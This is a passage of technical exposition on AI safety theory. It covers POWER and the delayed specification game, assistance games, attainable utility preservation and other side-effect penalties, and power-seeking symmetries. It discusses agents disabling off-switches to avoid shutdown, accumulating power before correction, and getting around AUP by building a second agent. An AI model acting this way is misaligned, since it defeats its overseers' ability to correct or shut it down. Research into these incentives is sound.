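Developing now is worth 7. If the owner waits but learns nothing, waiting is worth only 6, because the best choice next decade is to develop for 6 rather than keep a valley worth 5 on average. The owner should therefore develop now. If the owner will learn what the valley is worth before deciding, waiting earns 10 half the time and 6 the other half, or 8 on average. Learning therefore adds 2 to the value of waiting. Economists call this increase the quasi-option value. As in the corridor example, it is the difference between an average of maxima and a maximum of averages.

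Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's theory of investment. In the valley, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 1, which is the 8 available to an owner who can wait and learn minus the 7 available to one who must develop now or never. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. If further information can resolve it, delay may improve the decision, but by how much is an empirical question.

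Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied all-or-nothing choices or benefits that rise in proportion to the amount preserved, and their conclusion doesn't always hold in other cases. The results in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggest that the prospect of learning favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognised. It does so whenever information is worth more to a more flexible decision maker, but the effect can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

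The condition about information isn't always met. Suppose one corridor leads to five rooms with independent uniform rewards, as before. A second corridor leads to five similar rooms and a sixth that the agent knows is worth 0.9, but taking this corridor lowers the reward by 0.1 on every later step. An agent that will never learn the other rewards should choose the sixth room, which gives it 0.8 after the reduction, compared with an average of 0.5 in the first corridor. If the agent will learn all the rewards before choosing a room, the best of the six rooms averages about 0.922, or 0.822 after the reduction, while the best of the five averages 0.833. The corridor with fewer rooms is then the better choice, because information adds 0.333 to its value and only 0.022 to the value of the other.

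## What an agent should do when its reward will be revealed later

An agent in the corridor either learns the rewards in time or never learns them. Many agents instead have to start work on incomplete instructions, and someone tells them later what the work was for. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues model this as a game between a human and an AI assistant, and show that the assistant's expected score has two parts: the expected reward it collects before it learns its reward function, and the POWER of the state it is in when it learns that function.

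### The delayed specification game

The model is a special case of an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function but only the human knows it. The assistant starts with a distribution D over reward functions, and both players see the environment's state at every step.

In most assistance games, the human also acts in the environment, and the assistant can learn by watching. Turner and colleagues allow the human only to do nothing or to announce the entire reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Neither move changes the environment. The announcement comes at a random step t, and the assistant's actions don't affect the probabilities of when it comes. Until then, the assistant learns nothing about its reward, so it can't observe how much reward it is collecting.

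After the announcement, the assistant's problem is easy, at least in principle. The human always announces the true reward function, so the assistant can do no better than follow an optimal policy for it. Deciding what to do beforehand is difficult. Turner and colleagues call the policy the assistant follows until the announcement its prefix policy. For the driver with no passenger, a prefix policy might be to drive towards the station and wait there. Once a customer names a destination, the driver takes the best route to it.

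### Splitting the score in two

Suppose the reward function is R and the reveal comes at step t. The assistant follows its prefix policy from s₀ to sₜ, learns R there, and acts optimally from then on. Its score is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV\*_R(sₜ, γ)

The next step is to average over D. The assistant doesn't know R before the reveal, so the states it passes through are the same for every R, and each reward R(sᵢ) averages out to R̄(sᵢ), where R̄ is the expected reward function. In the last term the assistant picks its policy after learning R, so the average there is the average optimal value V\*_D. This gives

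R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV\*_D(sₜ, γ)

Turner and colleagues then multiply by 1−γ, so that the weights on all the steps add up to 1. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

V\*_D(s, γ) = R̄(s) + (γ/(1−γ)) · POWER_D(s, γ)

and so the last term becomes

(1−γ)γᵗR̄(sₜ) + γᵗ⁺¹ POWER_D(sₜ, γ)

The first piece of this continues the sum of expected rewards by one more step. The whole score is therefore

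(1−γ)[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + γᵗ⁺¹ POWER_D(sₜ, γ)

If the reveal time or the results of actions are random, the expected score is the average of this expression over them (Theorem 2.7 of the paper).

The two parts fit together because POWER leaves out the reward of the present state. When the reward function is revealed, the assistant is already in sₜ and will collect that state's reward whatever it does next, so that reward belongs with those it collected before the reveal. Knowing the reward function can only affect the rewards from the next state onward, which are the ones POWER includes.

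We can check this with the candy example. One of the three terminal states is worth 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and the agent learns which state it is after its first move, so t = 1. *Wait* has an expected reward of 0 and a POWER of 2/3, so waiting scores 0.81 × 2/3 = 0.54. *Candy* has an expected reward of 1/3 and a POWER of 1/3, so taking it scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 0.30. Dividing by 1−γ gives 5.4 and 3, the same scores as before.

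The weights on the expected rewards add up to 1−γᵗ⁺¹, and POWER has the remaining weight, γᵗ⁺¹. POWER therefore matters more when the agent is more patient or will learn its reward sooner.

| Step of the reveal | Weight of POWER at γ = 0.9 | Weight of POWER at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 200 | almost 0 | 0.13 |

If the reveal comes at step 0, the assistant never uses its prefix policy, so all prefix policies are equally good.

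### When acting well means maximising POWER

In Proposition 2.8, Turner and colleagues identify two conditions under which only the POWER term matters. If the expected reward is the same in every state, the assistant collects the same expected reward before the reveal wherever it goes. If γ = 1, the assistant cares only about its average reward in the long run, and a finite period of ignorance has no effect on that. In either case a prefix policy is optimal exactly when it maximises the expected value of

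γᵗ⁺¹ POWER_D(sₜ, γ)

This is the closest that the literature comes to saying that acting well under uncertainty is the same thing as gaining power.

Turner's usual example of independent uniform rewards meets the condition of equal expected rewards. Any POWER above the common average then equals what the agent gains by knowing the reward function when it chooses.

However, the agent maximises its POWER at the time of the reveal, which can differ from its POWER one step from now. Suppose the agent must choose between two routes. *Fork* leads directly to two terminal states. *Passage* leads only to *hall*, which leads to three other terminal states. The agent can't pause along the way, rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.5. *Fork* has POWER 0.667 and *passage* has POWER 0.625, so moving to *fork* seeks more POWER by the definition of power-seeking.

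If the reveal will certainly come at step 1, *fork* is also the better choice. If it comes at step 2, an agent that went to *fork* has already had to pick a terminal state blindly and has POWER 0.5, while an agent that took *passage* is in *hall* with POWER 0.75. If the reveal could come at either step, *passage* is better unless the chance of a reveal at step 1 is above 3/4. The best action can therefore be the one that seeks less POWER, even when every state has the same expected reward.

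When γ = 1, expected rewards may vary from state to state, so a state can have high POWER simply because its expected reward is high. The closed room, which is worth 0.8 per step, has POWER 0.8 even though an agent can't do anything in it. A corridor with three rooms has POWER 0.75. A perfectly patient assistant that learns the rewards while it is in the corridor would still do better to shut itself in the closed room, and doing so would maximise POWER.

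The result for γ = 1 also requires that the agent be certain to learn its reward function eventually. If it may never learn, it may collect rewards in ignorance forever, so those rewards matter even to a perfectly patient agent. That is why the earlier corridor with 100 rooms was a worse choice than the closed room when the agent had only an even chance of learning. If the expected reward is the same in every state, the possibility of never learning does not have this effect, because the agent collects the same expected reward in ignorance wherever it goes.

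### When POWER drops out

If POWER is the same in every state, it doesn't affect the choice of prefix policy. For example, an agent that can move from any state to any other in one step, and stay in whichever it likes, has equal POWER everywhere. Its location when the reward is revealed doesn't matter, so until then it should collect as much expected reward as it can.

Turner and colleagues cover this case in Proposition 2.8, but the statement contains a small error. It sums the expected rewards only through step t−1, while the proof correctly sums them through step t. The error matters when the reward is revealed at step 1, because the sum in the statement then includes only the starting state's reward. Every first move would look equally good, even though the first move determines the reward the agent collects at step 1.

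If POWER and expected reward are both the same in every state, all prefix policies are optimal. The same is true at γ = 0, where only the reward of the agent's current state counts.

POWER also has less influence the later the reveal comes, because γᵗ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero. Its influence vanishes only if the probability of a reveal by any given step goes to zero. The agent then can't do better than maximise the expected reward function, just like an agent that never learns. Turner and colleagues describe this as what happens when the expected delay grows without limit, but a long expected delay isn't enough. If the reveal comes at step 1 with probability one half, and otherwise only after a million steps, the expected delay is enormous, but POWER at step 1 still matters a great deal.

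For any fixed delay, a patient enough agent will care almost entirely about POWER, but for any fixed γ below 1, POWER becomes irrelevant if the delay is long enough.

### A constant chance of learning

In general, the best prefix policy depends on how long the assistant has waited. A driver who knows a booking will come through at noon can take short fares at 9:00 but should be in a good position by 11:55. The driver may therefore act differently in the same place at different times.

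This complication disappears if the reveal has the same probability p of coming at every step, starting with the first. The expected remaining wait is then 1/p steps, however long the human has been silent. An assistant that returns to a state faces the same problem it faced there before, so it has no reason to act differently. Some optimal prefix policy is therefore stationary, meaning it depends only on the current state.

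Theorem 2.9 shows how to find it. The assistant should behave as though it were in an ordinary MDP, with no uncertainty about its reward, in which each state has the reward

R′(s) = (1−p) · R̄(s) + p · V\*_D(s, γ)

and the discount rate is (1−p)γ.

The proof asks what each state contributes to the expected score. At step i, the assistant is still uninformed with probability (1−p)ⁱ, in which case it collects R̄(sᵢ) on average. It learns the reward function at exactly that step with probability (1−p)ⁱ⁻¹p, and everything from then on is worth V\*_D(sᵢ, γ). The contribution of step i is therefore

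γⁱ(1−p)ⁱR̄(sᵢ) + γⁱ(1−p)ⁱ⁻¹p V\*_D(sᵢ, γ) = γⁱ(1−p)ⁱ⁻¹ R′(sᵢ)

Multiplying every contribution by 1−p doesn't change which policy is best. It turns the contribution from step i into ((1−p)γ)ⁱ R′(sᵢ), which is the reward R′(sᵢ) discounted at the rate (1−p)γ. The starting state contributes the same amount under every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best either.

Turner wrote in his dissertation that he and his co-authors were surprised to find the new discount rate strictly below γ. It is lower because the prefix policy continues for another step only with probability 1−p. The assistant is as patient about its actual rewards as before, since V\*_D already includes everything after the reveal, discounted at the original rate.

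Writing V\*_D in terms of POWER again makes the trade-off easier to see:

R′(s) = R̄(s) + (pγ/(1−γ)) · POWER_D(s, γ)

POWER counts 9.9 times as much as expected reward when γ = 0.99 and the agent has a one-in-ten chance of learning its reward function at each step. The two count almost equally when the chance is one in a hundred, and POWER counts a tenth as much when it is one in a thousand.

The theorem also makes the problem much easier to solve. The assistant's original problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see everything that matters, in this case the reward function. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient method for it, whereas efficient methods for MDPs are well known. The assistant still needs V\*_D for every state, and in a large environment it would have to estimate this from a sample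 of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues justify the constant chance by supposing that the designers know only the average delay. Among distributions over whole numbers of steps with a given average, the one with a constant chance has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it assumes as little as possible beyond that average. This is a reasonable default, but it is not evidence that corrections arrive this way. For example, if a company reviews its systems every Friday, they face something closer to a known deadline.

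Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had already used a constant chance in a similar model. At each step, their agent's known task ends with probability 1−γ and an unknown one begins in the same environment. The new task is to reach a state chosen uniformly at random. An agent that breaks a vase during its first task can no longer put flowers in it if that is the next task. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a bonus for the average optimal value over possible future tasks. Turner and colleagues regard this method as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9. Krakovna and colleagues set the size of the bonus by hand, choosing the largest that still lets the agent complete its current task, while in the theorem it follows from p.

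Krakovna and colleagues also found a problem with the bonus. If a person in the environment is eating, any future task involving the food will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. This reasoning is sound under the agent's reward distribution, in which a state with the food uneaten is as likely to be the next goal as any other. The fault is in the distribution, which ignores that the person wants to eat. An assistant that followed Theorem 2.9 with the same D would have the same problem.

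### The corridor with a reveal

Consider again the closed room worth 0.8 per step and the corridor leading to five rooms with independent uniform rewards. The starting point and the corridor give no reward, and the agent learns the rewards after one step. If it goes into the corridor, it collects nothing up to the reveal and then has POWER 5/6. If it goes into the closed room, it collects 0.8 at the reveal and has POWER 0.8. Theorem 2.7 gives these scores:

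- corridor: γ² × 5/6
- closed room: (1−γ)γ × 0.8 + γ² × 0.8 = 0.8γ

The corridor has more POWER than the closed room at every γ, but it is better only if γ is above 0.96. Neither condition of Proposition 2.8 holds, because expected rewards differ between states and γ is below 1. If the corridor also gave a reward of 0.8 for the step spent in it, it would be better for any γ above 0.

Theorem 2.9 covers the case where the agent doesn't know how long it will have to wait. Suppose it can stay in the corridor as long as it likes and learns the rewards with probability p at each step. Comparing R′ for the corridor with R′ for the closed room shows that waiting in the corridor is better when p is above 24(1−γ)/γ. Since the average wait is 1/p steps, this means the average wait must be below γ/(24(1−γ)) steps.

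| γ | Average wait at which the corridor and the closed room are equally good |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 step |
| 0.98 | 2.0 steps |
| 0.99 | 4.1 steps |
| 0.999 | 41.6 steps |

An agent with γ = 0.99 should go into the closed room if it expects to wait five steps on average, because it gains only 0.033 per step from picking the best of five rooms and loses 0.8 for each step it spends in the corridor.

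### Weaker assumptions

These results assume that the assistant sees the full state, that the reveal is complete and truthful, that its timing doesn't depend on what the assistant does, and that the assistant learns nothing about its reward beforehand. Turner and colleagues concede that their model of the human is simplistic. Other researchers have studied assistance games without at least one of these assumptions, but none derives a formula as simple as Theorem 2.7.

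An assistant usually learns something by watching people work. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a human builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each time either of them places or removes a block, they earn 1 point if the change is correct and lose 1 if it is incorrect. The assistant infers the plan gradually from the human's actions. For example, when it builds the walls too high and the human removes one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest.

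Laidlaw and colleagues paired assistants with a computer model of a human player and tested them on houses that were not used in the assistants' training. On average, the human model alone completed 70.8% of the house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the AssistanceZero assistant, the pair completed 79.8%, and the human model placed or broke 158 blocks. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that gave no help. The researchers think that most of this assistant's guesses lost points early in training, so it learned to build little or nothing.

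Such a game has no single date at which to split the score, because each observation changes the expected reward function. An action may be worth taking for what the assistant will learn from the human's response, so the assistant's knowledge matters as well as its POWER. Some work is still useful before the assistant knows much. The assistant can dig the foundation with very little information about the plan, though it needs a lot to add the final decorations.

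*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses an approximation that treats the future as Theorem 2.7 does when t = 1. The robot plans as if it will be uncertain for one step and then know the goal perfectly. The paper calls the approximation optimistic in general, since uncertainty often lasts longer, but proves it exact for a class of games where one human action can identify the goal.

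What a robot learns about its reward can depend heavily on how it interprets people. In one example, a human and a robot are building one of two block shapes, A or B. The human can add a block at the side or on top. Only the side is correct for A, while either is correct for B. A robot that assumes the human is acting as if alone expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is A and 1/2 if it is B. If the robot initially gives A a probability of b, seeing a block at the side raises that to 2b/(1+b). Starting from 0.3, the probability rises only to 0.46, so the robot keeps building B. A block on top would make it more confident that the goal is B, so a human who wants A has no way to stop it.

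The human and the robot can resolve this ambiguity if both take account of how the robot learns. A human who wants B has a reason to put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt about the goal. A robot that expects this will read a block at the side as a sign that the human wants A. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the human announce the reward function directly.

A reveal may also be incomplete. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a human and an assistant play the same game over many rounds, and the assistant sees the human's action in each round but never the preference behind it. If there are more possible preferences than human actions, some preferences must lead to the same action, and the assistant can't tell them apart from that action alone. At the reveal, the assistant would then know only which group of reward functions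 contains the true one. POWER would overstate how much reward the assistant can expect, because it is calculated with a separate optimal policy for each reward function.

Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, drop the assumption that both players see the whole state. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes take an action that gives the human less information, even when another action with otherwise identical effects would give more. One reason is that the assistant's choice of action can signal something that only the assistant knows. Another is that, when the human decides by immediate results alone, withholding information can make the human's choice reveal more about their preferences. This second incentive disappears if the human can state those preferences, as in the delayed specification game. Partial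 observation would also complicate the POWER term, because an assistant that is unsure which state it is in can't always carry out the optimal policy for that state, even once it knows the reward function.

Many assistants also receive one task after another and have to prepare for all of them. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes robots that weigh the cost of the present task against the expected cost of later ones. In one example, a robot must clear a white block out of a red region to make room for another block. A short-sighted planner puts the white block in the blue region and must move it again when the next task needs that space. The anticipatory planner takes it straight to the white region, which makes the first task slightly more costly. The reasoning is the same as in Theorem 2.7, except that after each task is revealed, the robot is again uncertain about the next one.

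The assumption about timing is harder to relax, because an assistant that can hasten, delay or prevent its own correction has another way to affect its score. Turner and colleagues mention that an agent might wander too far away for anyone to correct it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers AI systems that can change what people want, in which case there may be no fixed reward function to reveal.

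## Penalising an agent for gaining or losing ability

The POWER an assistant builds up while waiting for its reward function could also help it stop people from correcting it. A designer might therefore prefer an assistant that stays able to pursue many goals but doesn't become more powerful in the meantime.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP), where "attainable utility" is another name for optimal value. The designer gives the agent a reward function for its task, which may be slightly wrong. AUP subtracts a penalty from this reward whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

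### The AUP reward

For taking action a in state s, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward function for the task, and R₁ to R_N are auxiliary reward functions, which the agent never pursues. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's expected score under Rᵢ if it takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for Rᵢ. ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Each term in the sum is the difference the action makes to the agent's ability to pursue one auxiliary goal, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

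The designer doesn't need to know the correct reward function or include it in the set. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary functions at random, giving each state a number between 0 and 1. They expected this to work because the same events affect many goals. Breaking a machine, for example, interferes with every goal that involves it, probably including the one the designer should have specified. In one of their test environments, five random functions were enough to prevent the damage.

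The 2019 version divides the sum of differences by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) instead of by N, so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. This scaling limits how large λ can be in tasks that end when the agent reaches its goal. Once the task is over, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty for finishing is exactly λ. If finishing earns a reward of 1 and λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

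### How AUP differs from the solution of the game

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues rewrite the solution of the delayed specification game so that it resembles AUP. Suppose the reveal has the same probability p at every step. By Proposition 3.3, a prefix policy is optimal if it maximises the reward

R̄(sₜ) − (p/(1−p)) · [V\*_D(s′ₜ, γ) − V\*_D(sₜ, γ)]

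discounted at the rate (1−p)γ. Here s′ₜ is the state the assistant would have reached by step t if it had done nothing from the start. If that state depends on chance, the formula uses the average over the possibilities.

The proof starts from Theorem 2.9, which gives each state the reward (1−p)R̄(s) + pV\*_D(s, γ). Turner and colleagues subtract pV\*_D(s′ₜ, γ) and divide by 1−p. Neither step changes which policy is best, since the assistant's actions can't affect the state it would have reached by doing nothing. The factor p/(1−p) has the same role as λ. It is 1/9 if p, the chance of a reveal at each step, is one in ten, and 1/99 if p is one in a hundred.

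The comparison with doing nothing does not affect the assistant's choices here, but it does in AUP, because the absolute value penalises any departure from inaction. Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals, making chairs and making tables. The table below shows how three rules would treat some of its options.

| Action | Best score for chairs | Best score for tables | AUP penalty (λ = 1) | Penalty for losses only | Change in average optimal value |
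|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the chair machine | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Take over another workshop | 9 | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Convert the chair machine to make tables | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

The game's solution rewards taking over the workshop, while AUP penalises it as heavily as breaking the machine. AUP gives its largest penalty to converting the machine, even though the conversion leaves average optimal value unchanged. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived AUP, or any other existing method, as a solution to the game.

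### Why penalise gains?

The main argument for penalising gains is that a robot can gain ability by preventing its own shutdown. Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by disabling the switch. A robot that is off can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises nearly all of its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing. Penalising only losses wouldn't discourage this, and rewarding gains would encourage it.

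The one-step formula above can miss most of this gain. A robot that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so its best attainable scores are almost the same whether it disables the switch now or waits. Turner and colleagues give an example with an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on. At γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250, but the one-step penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. To fix this, they had the agent predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compare this with doing nothing throughout. In the Correction test, the agent that used this longer comparison left the switch alone. A version that penalised only losses disabled it, as did an agent that used the one-step formula, unless λ was above 1.

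However, the symmetric penalty also discourages useful preparation, such as the waiting driver's trip to the station. More generally, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a side effect can be harmful, neutral or beneficial, and that the size of a change doesn't show which it is.

Penalising an agent for gaining or losing ability may also make it stop acting altogether. In a chaotic environment, even an ordinary movement can eventually change a great deal. A heavy penalty then prevents the agent from doing anything, while a light one may let it cause real damage. The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the distant results of its actions. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing.

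### Preserving future tasks

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues began as a reward for ability and became closer to a penalty for losing it. In its basic form, each state that doesn't end the task carries a bonus of

β(1−γ) · Σᵢ F(i)V\*ᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, V\*ᵢ(s) is the optimal value of s for that task, and β is a weight. The bonus corresponds to the second part of the reward in Theorem 2.9, with 1−γ in place of p. Like that reward, it pays the agent for gains in ability, which is why their agent had a reason to take a person's food.

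To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal. In an environment without randomness, its credit for each task is the smaller of the two agents' optimal values. It loses credit if it becomes less able than the idle agent, but gains none by becoming more able. Krakovna and colleagues prove that doing nothing is optimal in environments without randomness if this credit is the agent's only reward. The revised method is no longer a special case of Theorem 2.9, and it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch.

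The researchers tested the method in gridworlds, small grids of squares that an agent moves around. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent with the basic bonus took the sushi off the belt, while the agent with the revised bonus left it there. In three other gridworlds, an agent with no bonus averaged 1, 1 and 2 side effects per attempt, such as breaking a vase or pushing a box into a corner. Both versions of the bonus reduced these averages to zero when the researchers calculated optimal values exactly. When a neural network estimated the values, the averages were 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53.

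The imagined agent is idle from the start, whereas AUP's comparison at each step is with an agent that does nothing from then on. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the comparison is with inaction from the start, the robot has a reason to collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. AUP's comparison avoids this problem but can cause another. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. AUP with the longer comparison penalises the robot for opening the door, but once the door is open, the broken vase counts as the normal outcome, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

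### The Options and Damage experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP against their own criterion in two gridworlds. In Options, a crate stands between the agent and its goal, and taking the quickest route pushes the crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it. In Damage, a person paces in the agent's path, and the agent should avoid bumping into them. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and each trial lasts 20 steps.

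The researchers compared two agents. The ordinary agent followed an optimal policy for a reward function that gives 1 for each step on the goal and 0 otherwise. The AUP agent learned from the same rewards minus the one-step penalty, with 20 random auxiliary reward functions, λ = 0.01 and γ = 0.996. The researchers multiplied the task reward by 1−γ to offset the extra reward an agent can collect by staying on the goal.

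Each agent then received a correction at step 10. Its score was the reward it had collected by then under a new reward function, plus the optimal value of its position at step 10, with the usual discounting. Neither agent had seen the new reward function during training. The researchers used three sources of new reward functions:

- 1,000 random functions, with each state's reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1
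- the intended goal, which gives 1 for being on the goal and −2 for causing the side effect
- the negative of the intended goal, which gives −1 for being on the goal and 2 for causing the side effect

The table shows the AUP agent's score minus the ordinary agent's.

| New reward function | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: mean difference | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Random: median difference | +10.27 | −0.03 |
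| Random: share of functions where AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Intended goal | +472 | +495 |
| Negative of the intended goal | −2 | −20 |

An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would score 250. The average advantage on random functions was about 6% of that in Options and 0.5% in Damage. In Damage, the AUP agent did worse slightly more often than it did better, but by smaller amounts. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two environments gave such different results.

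The large differences for the intended goal are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed AUP to pass exactly these tests. The negative of that goal, which rewards the side effect, is a more informative test. The ordinary agent had already caused the side effect by step 10, but the AUP agent scored only slightly lower because it could still cause it after the correction.

The random functions weren't a very independent test, since they came from the same distribution as the auxiliary functions. The experiments also don't show that the absolute value matters. Without it, the formula penalises gains in ability and rewards losses, but an agent trained that way behaved just like the AUP agent in both environments. Turner and colleagues report this in an appendix without explaining it.

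Gridworlds this small let researchers calculate the optimal value for every new reward function and so score each agent exactly. The results support using the delayed specification score to measure side effects, because the agent that avoids the damage scores much better when the damage matters. They don't show whether AUP makes agents easier to correct, because the correction always came at step 10, whatever the agent did.

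### Larger environments and a way round the penalty

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, had already tried AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. It should also leave patterns of green cells undisturbed, but disturbing them doesn't affect its task reward. The researchers measured side effects by how much the final green patterns differed from those that would have developed without the agent.

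The researchers trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They did this because random rewards for individual states would have been too hard to learn from in such a large environment. They compared AUP with the learning algorithm PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
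|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Remove cells | about equal | about 75% |
| Create cells among more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These results come from the environments where the agents trained. When the researchers varied the settings on the easy task, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO, even with a new environment for every attempt. The researchers were surprised that one auxiliary function worked better than four or eight. They also had to choose the penalty weight, λ, carefully, because an agent stopped moving when λ was too high.

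*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary values with ratings from several overseers, which can be weaker models.

In his dissertation, Turner says he has no method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. An agent can get around AUP by building a second agent. The penalty depends only on what the first agent could achieve, so the second can gather power without increasing the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that this avoids penalties for gaining ability but not penalties for losing it. The second agent must be outside the first one's control by the time it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities would count as the first agent's own, and building it must not incur a large penalty. Naiff and Goel consider these restrictions too loose to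 stop an agent from avoiding the half of AUP's penalty that was meant to keep it from accumulating power.

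## Which symmetries make options powerful for most reward functions

Designers need protection against power-seeking only if the goals they might give an agent tend to reward it. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions favor power-seeking. Their proofs depend on how they define "most", because there are infinitely many reward functions.

### Counting reward functions

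In the candy example, infinitely many reward functions favour each choice, waiting or taking the candy. The probability of each kind of reward function depends on the reward distribution, so it doesn't give a single answer to which kind is more common. For a perfectly patient agent, waiting is optimal with probability 2/3 under independent uniform rewards, but never if *candy* always has the largest reward.

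Turner and colleagues instead sort reward functions into finite groups and count within each group. Two reward functions are in the same group if they assign the same numbers and differ only in which states get them.

Suppose going left leads to a terminal state A, while going right lets the agent choose between terminal states B and C. The agent is so patient that only the terminal state matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 1 and 0, one to each state.

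| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | left |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | right |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | right |

Right is best in four of the six. The count would be the same for any three different numbers, since it depends only on where the largest one goes.

A permutation φ sends each state to a state, with no two sent to the same one. Applying φ to a reward function R moves each state's reward to the state where φ sends it, giving the reward function φ·R. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from R. These permutations can also move the rewards of states the agent only passes through. The candy example has five states, so if their rewards all differ, the orbit has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. A perfectly patient agent should wait under 80 of these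 reward functions.

Equal rewards make orbits smaller and can produce ties. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the orbit has only three members. Going right is strictly better when A has the reward of 0, and the two directions tie in the other two cases.

The definition of "for most" allows for ties. It compares two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. The first is at least as large as the second *for most reward functions* if every orbit has at least as many members that make the first strictly larger as members that make it strictly smaller. At least half of every orbit then makes the first quantity at least as large as the second.

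Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit. A tie is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. But the condition has to hold in every orbit, so a designer can't escape the result by choosing special reward values. Each member gets one vote, however likely anyone is to choose it as a goal, and whether that is a sensible way to count is a separate question.

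The same definition works for reward distributions. If we draw a reward function from a distribution D and apply φ to it, the result has distribution φ·D. The orbit of D contains all the distributions produced this way. A distribution that always gives the same reward function is a special case, so the theorems about distributions also cover single reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting D changes nothing, so its orbit has one member and a result that holds for most distributions in the orbit holds for D.

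### When one state's options contain a copy of another's

Suppose we swap *lower left* with *lower right* and *upper left* with *upper right* in the left/right environment. Staying in *lower left* then becomes staying in *lower right*, and alternating between the two left states becomes alternating between the two right states. So everything the agent can do from *lower left* has a counterpart from *lower right*. From *lower right*, the agent also has a third option, which is to move to *upper right* and stay there.

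In general, the options at one state contain a copy of those at another if some permutation of the states turns every useful option at the second state into an option at the first. The permutation must only swap pairs of states, leaving any others where they are. An option here is a visit distribution, and it is useful if it is non-dominated, meaning strictly the best for some reward function. The match must be exact, so the agent has to spend the same discounted time in each pair of corresponding states at every discount rate.

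The copied option doesn't have to be useful at the richer state. Alternating is dominated in *lower right*, but it is still available there.

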